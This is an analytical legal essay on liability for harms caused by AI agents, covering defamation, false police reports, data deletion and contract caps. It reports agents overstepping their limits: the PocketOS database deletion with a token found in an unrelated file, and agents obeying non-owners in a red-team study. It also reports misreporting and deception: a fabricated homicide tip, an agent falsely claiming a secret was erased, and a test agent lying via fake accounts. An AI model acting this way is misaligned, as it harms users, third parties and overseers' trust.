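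At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model submitted a tip about a real homicide through a Philadelphia police website. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", named a street mentioned on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The page contained no description of the perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model left the name and contact fields empty, perhaps because of the ban on entering personal data. If so, it followed its written limits while doing something that nobody who wrote them would have wanted.

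Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say the company told them about it on 7 October, but a note in Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. Bot Mutiny cites a news report that the company and the police met the day after the first notice, which may explain the difference.

The tip never reached homicide investigators because the website had marked it as spam, though officials did not explain why. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They treat tips as leads to verify, and credited these safeguards with limiting the incident's effect. But the department said the safeguards "do not diminish the seriousness of an AI system presenting fabricated information", in a statement quoted in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). If the page had described a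 suspect, the same sentence might have looked like a genuine sighting.

Anthropic believes the model was producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. The company attributes most of the actions in its report to persistence, but the model faced no obstacle here. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring detects such behaviour. Its agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*.

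### Defamation

Defamation is injuring someone's reputation with a false statement. In the United States, a plaintiff generally has to prove that a false and damaging statement of fact about them was published to at least one other person, that the defendant was at fault and, in many cases, that the statement caused actual harm. Several people and companies have sued over what AI systems wrote about them.

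| Suit | What the AI output said | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzling from a gun-rights group | Georgia | Trial court ruled for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Minnesota's attorney general was suing a solar company over its sales practices | Minnesota | Filed March 2025; no ruling on the merits by the end of 2025 |
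| Starbuck v. Meta | A conservative activist took part in the 2021 Capitol riot | Delaware | Settled, August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist had committed sexual crimes | Delaware | Filed October 2025; no ruling on the merits by the end of 2025 |

All four cases concern chatbots or search summaries that answered a question somebody typed, not agents that published something on their own. They are still the closest American cases, and of the four, only Walters has reached a judgment on the merits.

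An opinion is not defamatory unless it implies a false fact. "Prejudice" and "gatekeeping" are mostly opinion, and the post's central complaint was partly true, since Shambaugh did refuse the code because an AI had written it. A defamation claim by him would have to rest on the invented details. In Walters, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it produced the embezzlement story. The court also held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the journalist quickly established that the story was false. This reasoning helps chatbot developers much more than it helps the deployer of an agent, because warnings to a model's user don't reach the people who read what the model publishes. The MJ Rathbun blog identified its author as an AI agent, but many readers still believed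 the post.

Publication is easier to prove. American law requires only that someone deliberately or carelessly communicate the statement to a person other than its subject, and posting it on a public blog plainly meets that requirement. The 400 notices of default in the invoice case are less clear, because each went only to the customer accused of defaulting. If the agent had copied in a customer's bank, the firm would have published the accusation.

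Courts outside the United States have given little weight to the sort of argument a deployer might make, that the agent was the one who published. In Fairfax Media v. Voller (2021), Australia's High Court held that media companies had published the comments strangers left on their Facebook pages, because they had set up the pages and encouraged comments, even though they had not known what the comments contained. A regional court in Kiel, Germany, went further in 2024. It held a business information service responsible for automatically publishing a false notice that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. No person had handled the entry, but the court held the service responsible because it had chosen to publish by automated means. Someone who gives an agent a blog and tells it to post often is in much the same position.

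### Whose state of mind counts

Fault is harder to prove, because it depends on what somebody knew or should have done, and in the matplotlib case perhaps no person wrote or read the text before it went online. Under American law, public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it and published anyway. Private individuals usually need to prove only negligence. Shambaugh would probably count as a private individual, since the Supreme Court held in 1979 that defendants cannot turn someone into a public figure through the defamation itself.

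Actual malice in defamation law is a person's state of mind. In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the newspaper had printed an advertisement that articles in its own files contradicted. The Supreme Court held that the files did not prove the newspaper knew the advertisement was false, because the people responsible for publishing it had to have known. An agent's log seems closer to those files than to an employee's mind. Even if the log showed that the agent had found the correct facts and written something else, a public figure would still have to show what the deployer knew.

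A plaintiff can try to overcome this by giving the company notice of the falsehood. The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in 2023 that an AI company could be acting with actual malice if it keeps producing a particular falsehood after someone has reported it. Robby Starbuck, the activist in two of the suits, says he told both companies about the false statements and their systems kept making them. Meta's settlement left the argument untested. The argument also works better against a chatbot that repeats a falsehood than against an agent that publishes it once, before the victim can warn anybody.

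But a deployer who learns of a post can take it down. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the common law, people are liable for the continued publication of defamatory material if they know it is on property they control and unreasonably fail to remove it. The MJ Rathbun deployer knew of the reaction within days and left the agent running. Applying a rule about walls and noticeboards to a blog is a stretch, but a fairly modest one if the defendant owns the blog.

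Under the negligence standard, a court can look at how MJ Rathbun's deployer set up and supervised the agent. The deployer gave it a combative character and a public blog, told it to answer critics without asking, and did not read the post before it was published. In the deployer's favor, the agent was supposed to write about code, and nobody told it to write about people. The Walters court refused to find OpenAI negligent merely because it knew that ChatGPT made mistakes, reasoning that this would amount to liability without fault. But OpenAI could show that it had given warnings and tried to reduce errors, while MJ Rathbun's deployer could show little more than an instruction not to be "an asshole".

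In England and Wales, a defamation claimant does not have to prove fault, but since the Defamation Act 2013 must show serious harm to reputation. Under the Defamation Act 1996, someone who was not the author, editor or commercial publisher of a statement has a defence if they took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect that they were helping to publish something defamatory. The 1996 Act defines the author as the statement's originator. It is not obvious that this covers a deployer who never saw the text, or that it covers software, which cannot be a defendant. If the deployer is not the author, the case depends on whether it took reasonable care, even though the claimant does not have to prove fault.

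The claim in Walters was also weak because the plaintiff conceded that he had suffered no damage. Shambaugh might have a similar problem, because he published his own account at once and later wrote that it had worked, at least for now. Wolf River's claim is stronger on this point because the company says it lost customers who had read Google's summary.

### When someone relies on a wrong answer

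False information can also cost its reader money without harming anyone's reputation. In common-law countries, the usual claim for such a loss is negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence that covers careless statements. In Canada, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the defendant made it carelessly, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

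In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its website chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because it did not allow such claims after travel, as another page of its website explained. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

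Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt did not have to check one page of the site against another. It also found that the airline had not shown that it took reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

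The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind any court. Its reasoning on fault still suits agents well, because Air Canada was at fault for giving customers the chatbot without taking care that it was accurate, whether or not anyone there knew what it had told Moffatt. The claim also depends on the relationship between the parties. An airline owes its customers care in what it tells them about fares, but a stranger who reads an agent's blog usually has no such relationship with the deployer. American courts mostly confine the claim to people whom the defendant meant to guide in a business matter. The claim also requires that someone relied on the information, and in Philadelphia nobody relied on the tip.

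### False reports to authorities

Filing false information with the police is a crime in many places, but normally only for someone who knows it is false. In Pennsylvania, it is an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. The Philadelphia tip fits this description, except that no person had that knowledge. The tip was filed in July, and Anthropic's staff did not know it existed until 28 September, which is too late to meet the knowledge requirement.

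A prosecutor could try to prove knowledge in other ways. Some American courts have added together what different employees of a company knew, but a model is not an employee. Deliberately avoiding the truth can also count as knowledge, but under the Supreme Court's 2011 test, the defendant must have believed a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Anyone who asks a model to perform example tasks on random webpages should expect it to type invented details into forms. But expecting invented details somewhere on the internet is much weaker than believing that a false witness statement is about to reach the police, and looks more like carelessness, which the offence does not cover.

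Other jurisdictions have the same gap. The main American federal offence of making false statements to government agencies could cover the visa applications, but only if the defendant acted knowingly and willfully. In England and Wales, the offence of wasting police time includes pretending to have information relevant to an inquiry, but this too must be done knowingly. Someone who orders an agent to send tips they know to be false commits these offences, because the agent is only a means of delivery. The knowledge requirement protects deployers who never looked at what the agent was filing as much as those who made an honest mistake.

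### Who can use Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US federal statute, may block even a good defamation claim. It bars courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that *another* "information content provider" supplied. An information content provider is any person or entity responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. Someone defamed in a forum post can therefore sue the person who wrote it but generally not the forum.

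The hosting platform has the strongest protection. GitHub hosted the MJ Rathbun blog but contributed nothing to its content. Since Zeran v. America Online, a 1997 appeal decision, courts have generally held that a platform keeps its protection even after being told that a post is false. A plaintiff could argue that an agent is not a "person or entity", so no *other* provider supplied the post. But the deployer and the developer are persons or entities, and a court would probably treat at least one of them as the source.

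It is much less certain whether Section 230 protects the developer. When a model composes a sentence that nobody typed, the company that trained it seems at least partly responsible for creating that sentence. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, and the statute's two original sponsors have said that it does not cover generative AI. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in Walters. The counter-argument is that a model only rearranges what its training data and its user supply, as a search engine does when it displays an extract. This argument is plausible when a model copies a false claim from a website, but weak when it makes one up. A 2023 Senate bill would have expressly excluded generative AI from the protection, but Congress did not pass it. As of late 2025, no American appeals court had decided whether Section 230 covers generative AI.

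The deployer's position has attracted less attention. Section 230 protects users as well as providers, and in 2006 California's Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's article. A deployer might argue that posting a model's text is no different, since the model's developer supplied the words. But the deployer also supplied a goal, a character and a place to publish. A federal appeals court held in Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008) that a website loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Telling an agent to be a "God" that does not stand down arguably contributes to an attack on a critic. A deployer who gave only neutral instructions would have a stronger claim to protection.

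If courts accepted both arguments, the developer and the deployer would each name the other as the provider of the information, and the victim could sue neither. A court could avoid that result because the words "in whole or in part" allow it to treat both as creators of the same text. Section 230 applies only to information that somebody else provided, so it would give Anthropic little protection in a case like Philadelphia, where one company both trained the model and deployed it.

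### Correction and takedown

Money is often the wrong remedy. Shambaugh needed the post removed and its readers told that it was wrong, and American courts are poor at ordering either. They rarely order a statement removed before a trial has established that it is false, because the First Amendment strongly disfavours restraints on speech. After a trial, many will forbid a defendant to repeat the specific words found false.

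Some states encourage correction indirectly. In Georgia, a plaintiff cannot recover punitive damages without having asked for a correction or retraction, and this counted against Walters. These laws depend on there being a publisher to write to. For the first six days after the attack, there was only an agent's account to write to, and the post stayed up even after the agent produced an apology.

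European law gives more weight to removal. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a hosting service that learns of illegal content must remove it promptly or lose its protection from liability. In England and Wales, a court that has ruled for the claimant can order a website operator to take the statement down. The operator can also lose its defence if it ignores a proper complaint and the claimant cannot identify who posted the statement, as when an agent's deployer is anonymous. German courts grant early injunctions fairly readily. In September 2025 a Hamburg court provisionally barred xAI from letting its chatbot Grok repeat a false claim that the campaign group Campact received public money. The claim had appeared on Grok's account on X.

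The EU's data protection regulation also gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. In March 2025, the advocacy group noyb relied on the regulation's accuracy rules in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority, after ChatGPT had told a Norwegian user that he had murdered two of his children. A falsehood is harder to correct in a model than in a blog post, because the model may not store it as a sentence and can generate it again from patterns spread across its parameters. Developers mostly respond by blocking particular outputs.

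A correction can mislead too. Ars Technica said that its article "did not meet our standards", and some readers took this to mean that the agent had never attacked Shambaugh. He asked the site to restore the text and give the specific reason for the retraction. The Philadelphia tip was far easier to correct, because it existed in one place and one department controlled the record. Even so, the police could not discount it until somebody told them it was false.

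### Falsehoods that injure nobody in particular

The Philadelphia tip didn't name or describe anyone, so nobody could sue for defamation. If it had identified a neighbour, that person might have had a claim, though American courts often protect statements to the police unless the speaker acted with malice. The invented quotations in Ars Technica did identify a person, Shambaugh, but they were sensible and close to his real views, and a false quotation is defamatory only if it makes people think less of the person quoted.

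The police have little to claim either. They did not rely on the tip, and it cost them almost nothing until Anthropic told them about it. Even if detectives had spent a week on it, the city might not have recovered the cost, because many American courts do not let cities charge the person responsible for ordinary public services unless a statute allows it. The victim's relatives might be distressed to learn that a machine had invented a witness, but American courts seldom award damages for distress alone and usually require outrageous conduct or a close connection to physical danger.

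One false tip does little damage, but the same fault repeated across many agents could fill a tip line with plausible but false sightings and bury the real ones. No single filing would cause enough loss to be worth a lawsuit, and the people worst affected, such as a family whose case moves more slowly, could hardly prove which filing caused the delay. A private claim requires an identifiable victim with a provable loss, but a regulator can act without one. So can an agency that controls its own forms, for example by requiring a verified contact before it accepts a tip, though that would also turn away genuine witnesses who are afraid to give their names.

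## Deleted data, unwanted contributions and lost working time

An agent can cause losses without publishing or filing anything false, for example by deleting records a business needs, obeying somebody with no right to instruct it, or sending strangers work they then have to check. The victims mostly lose time or money, and many legal systems compensate those losses less readily than an injury or a broken machine.

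### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company. It makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds. The agent was made by Cursor, an AI coding company, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The cloud provider Railway stored the data.

The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the system, when it found that a login credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It needed an API token to do that, a kind of password that one program uses with another, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses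 and did not know that it could also delete data.

The volume held the live database, and its backups seemed to disappear with it. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken its own rules against destructive commands. As Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out, a model generates such a confession from the conversation so far, so the confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

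On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients no longer had an account, although the payment system was still billing them.

The data still existed. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, and that its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News his team restored everything within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. The restoration took place on Sunday. Crane had publicly alerted Railway within ten minutes of discovering the deletion, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Much of the disruption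 therefore came from the delay in finding out that the data was safe.

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cursor had advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop an agent from damaging live systems, and Railway let a single command delete a volume without asking for confirmation. He put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility.

Railway accepted part of this. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that deletions made through the website could be undone for 48 hours, but those made by direct command took effect at once. Railway has since applied the delay to both. Cooper nevertheless described the cause as a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent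 that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that many people online blamed Crane himself.

Crane and Railway also disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted, which would matter in court. Crane wrote that they could not be limited to particular tasks or environments. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens were available, but conceded that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. If Abdelwahab is right, PocketOS granted more access than it needed to, though Railway's design made that mistake easy.

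Similar deletions followed. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that an agent running on Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* that another agent, told to renumber some pages, had deleted the professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes.

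### Orders from people without authority

Nobody asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything. An agent can also do similar damage at the request of someone who has no authority over it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks and invited 20 AI researchers to try to break them.

Each agent ran on its own virtual machine using OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun. It had an email account, access to a chat server and permission to run any command on its machine. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent's owner was the researcher who had set it up and was in effect its deployer. The other researchers could message the agent but had no authority over it.

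One of them told an agent called Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret, and then asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, and when she kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account. It asked her to confirm, she did, and it wiped its mail setup. Ash's owner, who had spent a long time getting email to work, had to reinstall it by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but it had erased only the setup on its own machine, and the owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

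Two other agents carried out most of what a non-owner asked, including listing and transferring files, and refused mainly when a request looked openly suspicious. Ash gave another non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. A non-owner also told two agents to reply to each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), roughly the length of a short novel. That costs very little, but one agent also set up a scheduled task to check for new messages indefinitely.

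The study looked for failures and did not try to measure how often they happen. Its agents also had far more freedom than a careful business would allow. But the study does show that asking for confirmation does little good if the agent asks the wrong person. The owners had agreed to the testing. Outside a laboratory, a person who talked an agent into wiping someone's email might be liable for the damage, but the victim would first have to find out who sent the messages.

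### Demands on other people's attention

Checking what an agent sends takes time, even if the recipient rejects it. When AISI's test agent submitted malicious code to a software project in July 2026, Sinan Can Demir, an outsider and 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, was the first to raise the alarm, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). He posted a warning, and the agent replied through fake accounts, insisting that he was mistaken. Demir told Reuters that he thought the agent was human "because it was clearly lying to me" (interview carried by Carrier Management, 2026).

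AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates the agents' misconduct to between 25 and 28 July. The misconduct ended when the institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic and shut down the tests within an hour. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. Neither AISI nor Anthropic, whose model it was testing, had any arrangement with the people who ended up doing the checking. According to Liu and Gold's *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (2026), Anthropic stressed that AISI had tested the model under "deliberately permissive conditions".

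Malicious contributions are rare, but volunteers also have to deal with many ordinary ones. Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a free program for querying data. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, he reports that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 of them in under three hours. Lamb used to review every newcomer's work carefully because writing a contribution took effort. He now thinks most new contributions come from a short prompt to an AI tool, with little or no human checking. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, he says that when he comments on them, he often gets what look like unedited AI replies within minutes.

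A Linux Foundation survey found that about a quarter of incoming pull requests may be "AI slop", meaning low-value generated work (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report*). Large projects suffer most, and their maintainers named burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that the number of contributions maintainers flagged as slop peaked in May 2026. Projects rarely accepted these contributions and usually closed them within three days. Contributors had disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of cases.

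These figures do not show how many contributions agents made without being asked. A person may have told an agent to send a particular change, and some maintainers flagged a contribution only because they thought it looked like AI. Not every unwanted contribution is bad. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent that sent technically correct fixes to many popular projects and quickly built a reputation that would take a human developer months to earn. Maintainers still had to read the fixes to confirm they were correct.

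Using AI to review contributions as well has not solved the problem. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Tunc, 2026) examined projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer in 2025. Reviews of human contributions became faster, but the projects received more contributions and their maintainers had more reviewing to do. Human contributions later declined, while bot contributions stayed higher than before.

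### Financial loss without injury or damage

The rental firms that had no bookings on Saturday morning lost money, but nobody was hurt and none of their cars was damaged. Lawyers call this pure economic loss. In many legal systems, a person who carelessly causes such a loss does not have to pay for it unless an exception applies.

In the English case of Spartan Steel v. Martin (1972), contractors digging up a road carelessly cut the power cable to a factory that was melting metal. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for the metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It awarded nothing for the £1,767 of profit on four further melts that the factory could not carry out while the power was off. The same carelessness caused all three losses, and all were easy to foresee, but only the first two followed from damage to the factory's property.

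Courts give two main reasons for the rule. One mistake can cost thousands of people money, so without a limit the liability could be far out of proportion to the fault. People can also protect themselves against financial loss by contract or insurance. The first reason applies well to agents, since an agent that makes a single deletion at a cloud provider can stop hundreds of businesses that the agent's developer has never heard of. The second is less convincing for a rental firm that did not know its supplier was using an agent.

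Countries and even neighbouring courts apply the rule differently:

| Jurisdiction | Rule on careless financial loss | Example or source |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Generally no claim, with exceptions such as careless advice | Spartan Steel (1972) |
| California | Generally no claim without injury, property damage or a special relationship | Businesses that lost customers after a gas leak drove residents away could not sue (2019) |
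| New Jersey | Claim possible if the defendant could foresee loss to an identifiable group | An airline could sue after a chemical leak emptied its terminal (1985) |
| Germany | No general claim, since the main rule protects listed interests such as health and property | Civil Code, section 823(1) |
| France | No special bar, but the claimant must prove fault and a direct, certain loss | Civil Code, article 1240 |

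A rental firm in New Jersey could argue that anyone who builds a coding agent for business software should foresee losses among that software's users. The firm would still have to show that it belonged to a group the developer could identify in advance, which is harder when the loss is caused by a general-purpose agent than when it is caused by a leaking tank beside an airport. In California, the firm would probably need a closer link to the developer.

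The rule mostly limits claims for carelessness. In most countries, someone who sets out to ruin a business can be liable for its financial losses. That is little help to the injured business when an agent acts unasked, because often no person intended the loss.

### Whether data counts as property

A victim of deletion could avoid the rule by showing that the agent damaged the victim's property. If the lost bookings were property, the victim might also recover the income that depended on them, as the claimant in Spartan Steel recovered £400 of lost profit.

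One argument for treating deleted data as property damage is that deleting a file changes the state of a disk, and a disk is property. But PocketOS didn't own the storage that held its data, and Railway's disks presumably worked as well after the deletion as before. A more practical argument is that a business that would recover the cost of a burned paper ledger loses just as much when somebody erases the electronic version.

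English courts have resisted that comparison. In Your Response v. Datateam (2014), a company that managed a publisher's subscriber database refused to hand it over until the publisher paid its fees. The Court of Appeal held that the company had no right to do so, because nobody can possess a database as they possess goods. An Act of December 2025 confirms that, in England and Wales, a thing can be property even if it is neither a physical thing nor an enforceable right, the two traditional categories. The Act was written mainly with crypto-tokens in mind and leaves courts to decide what qualifies. Ordinary files are a difficult case, because copying a file doesn't take it from its holder.

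New York's highest court was more willing to treat electronic records like paper. In Thyroff v. Nationwide (2007), it allowed an insurance agent to sue a company for conversion, the civil wrong of taking or interfering with someone else's property, after the company cut off his access to customer records on its computer system. Conversion requires a deliberate act of control over the property, so it fits a company that locks somebody out better than a deployer whose AI agent deletes the wrong storage volume.

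The EU's new product liability directive avoids the question by listing the destruction or corruption of data as a separate kind of harm, though it excludes data used for professional purposes. Someone whose agent deleted their family photographs could therefore claim, but PocketOS could not, and the law professor with the missing lecture notes probably could not either.

Even if a claimant won the argument about property, the court would still have to decide how much the data was worth. PocketOS got its data back, so its own loss was mainly two days of work and some damaged relationships with clients. English law allows a business to claim for staff time spent dealing with a wrong, but the Court of Appeal held in Aerospace Publishing v. Thames Water (2007) that the business must prove how much time its staff spent and that this significantly disrupted its work. The time can be hard to prove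 because few people keep timesheets during an emergency. Crane wrote that he was documenting everything and had contacted lawyers, which would help.

### Losses too small to sue over

Volunteers have an even weaker claim than businesses, since they lose no wages when they spend an evening reviewing code. Suppose an agent sends an unwanted change to 500 projects and each maintainer spends 20 minutes rejecting it. Together they lose about 167 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work. At $60 an hour, that time is worth $10,000, but each project has lost only $20, which is too little for anyone to pay a lawyer or even a court fee to recover.

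Group lawsuits suit this situation poorly, although they exist partly to deal with it. American class actions require members' claims to have enough in common, but each maintainer would have received a different change and spent a different amount of time on it. In Lloyd v. Google (2021), the UK Supreme Court stopped a data protection claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users because the claimant did not try to prove what each of them had suffered. Maintainers would also need a legal wrong to sue over. A project that invites public contributions would have little ground to complain about receiving one unless the sender broke its rules or used deception as the AISI agent did.

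Projects therefore protect themselves in other ways. DataFusion has limited how many pull requests a contributor can have open at once, and Lamb now gives priority to people who use the software. These measures cost nothing in legal fees, but some genuine newcomers will get less help than they would have two years ago. Those newcomers never dealt with an agent, and no court would compensate them for the lost help.

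### What a contract leaves uncompensated

If the victim is the deployer, it usually has a contract with the company that supplied the agent, and a claim for breach of contract can cover purely financial loss. In the United States, many courts do not let a business sue its supplier in negligence for losses the contract could have dealt with. But the supplier normally writes the contract, and standard software terms tend to limit the supplier's liability.

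Under a warranty disclaimer, the supplier provides the agent "as is" and does not promise that it will be accurate, reliable or suitable for the customer's purpose. The customer may then be unable to show that a deletion broke the contract. But if the supplier's advertising promised that the agent would not damage live systems, the customer could argue that it bought the agent because of that promise. Suppliers anticipate this argument with a clause stating that the written contract is the entire agreement and that the customer relied on nothing else.

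Even if the supplier broke the contract, another clause often excludes indirect or consequential losses, and many contracts also exclude lost profits and lost data. Courts disagree about which losses are indirect. In the invented invoice case, the $30,000 of staff time spent correcting the notices might be a direct loss, while the customer's lost $200,000 contract is much more likely to be excluded.

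A cap then limits whatever remains. Many caps equal the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose the invoice firm has compensated its customer for the lost contract, bringing its total loss to $230,000, and no exclusion applies. The invented figures below show what it could recover from the agent's maker at different prices.

| Monthly fee | Cap (12 months' fees) | Loss left uncompensated | Share of loss recovered |
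|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $600 | $229,400 | 0.3% |
| $500 | $6,000 | $224,000 | 2.6% |
| $5,000 | $60,000 | $170,000 | 26% |

The cap depends on what the agent cost, which has little to do with how much harm it can cause. An agent that costs $50 a month can write to 400 customers as easily as one that costs $5,000. Suppliers answer that they could not sell anything for $50 a month if every sale exposed them to a $230,000 loss, and that the customer knows better than the supplier how much could be lost. Both points are fair, but a customer can only allow for a risk it understands, and Crane had no idea what his token could do.

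Each contract in a chain can also have its own cap. A software company might have 300 clients, each paying $200 a month under a contract that caps liability at a year's fees. If an agent deletes the company's database and every client loses $8,000, each can recover at most $2,400 and bears the other $5,600. The software company then owes its clients $720,000, but if it pays $500 a month for the agent under the same kind of cap, it can recover only $6,000 from the agent's maker. A small software company could go bankrupt, and its clients might then not receive even the $2,400.

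An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses, and it can make the deployer's position worse. Suppliers of AI tools often promise to cover copyright claims over what the tool produces, and in return the deployer commonly promises to cover claims that arise from how it uses the tool. If the customer who lost the $200,000 contract sued the agent's maker directly, the maker could pass the claim back to the invoice firm, along with, say, $50,000 in legal costs. The firm's promise may have no cap, even though the maker's liability to the firm is capped.

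Courts do not enforce every such clause. New York courts do not apply caps to gross negligence, meaning reckless disregard for others' rights. German law prevents a supplier from using standard terms to avoid liability for gross negligence, and restricts caps on liability for ordinary negligence that concerns the main purpose of the contract. In England and Wales, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many liability limits in a supplier's standard terms to be reasonable, though it does not apply to most international sales.

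Two English software cases show how uncertain that test is. In St Albans v. ICL (1996), faulty software overstated a city's population, so the council set its local tax too low. The contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000. The courts held the cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier was a large company with £50 million of insurance. But in Watford Electronics v. Sanderson (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a limit equal to the price of the system, about £104,600, against a claim for £5.5 million. Both sides were experienced businesses and had negotiated the terms. A small firm that clicked "accept" on an agent's standard terms has a better argument than Watford did, but it would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out whether it could recover more than the cap.

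## Tracing an action to a person or company

A victim with a good claim still needs to know whom to sue. The invoice firm's customers do, because the notices came from a supplier they deal with. Someone who has no dealings with the deployer may have only an account name. MJ Rathbun's deployer came forward after six days but stayed anonymous, and the AI Incident Database lists both the deployer and the model as unknown.

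### From the harmful act to the deployer

Several records connect a harmful act to the person who set the agent running, and different companies hold them.

| Link | What the record shows | Who holds it | How a victim could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account used | Contact and payment details, network address | Platform, email service or bank | Court order |
| Agent instance | Which run took the action, and when | Deployer, or a company that hosts the agent | Court order, or disclosure in a lawsuit |
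| Agent software | Version, standing instructions, available tools | Maker of the software and deployer | Public documentation, or disclosure in a lawsuit |
| Model | Text the model received and produced, and the paying account | Company that runs the model | Court order, if the company can find the right session |
| Goals and permissions | What the deployer asked for, allowed and approved | Deployer, and partly the company that runs the model | Disclosure in a lawsuit |

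Tracing usually starts with the account the agent used. Platforms rarely hand over a user's details on request, so the victim generally needs a court order. In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena the platform. Because courts protect anonymous speech, many require evidence before they allow the subpoena. In Dendrite v. Doe (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required claimants to try to notify the anonymous poster and to produce evidence for each element of their claim. In Doe v. Cahill (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court required only evidence within the claimant's control. The Delaware test is easier for an agent's victim to meet, because the victim can show what a post said but cannot know what the deployer told the agent to do.

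English courts can order anyone who has become mixed up in a wrong, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer. The House of Lords established this in Norwich Pharmacal (1973). The claimant normally pays the cost of complying and must have an arguable case that somebody committed a wrong. Such a case is fairly simple to make for a false and damaging post, because English defamation law does not require fault. It is harder for deleted data, since a platform could object that nobody has yet shown that any person was careless.

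The platform may hold only a throwaway email address and an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that an IP address may not reliably identify a particular agent. If the agent ran on a rented server, the address leads to the hosting company, and the victim needs a second court order to learn who rented it.

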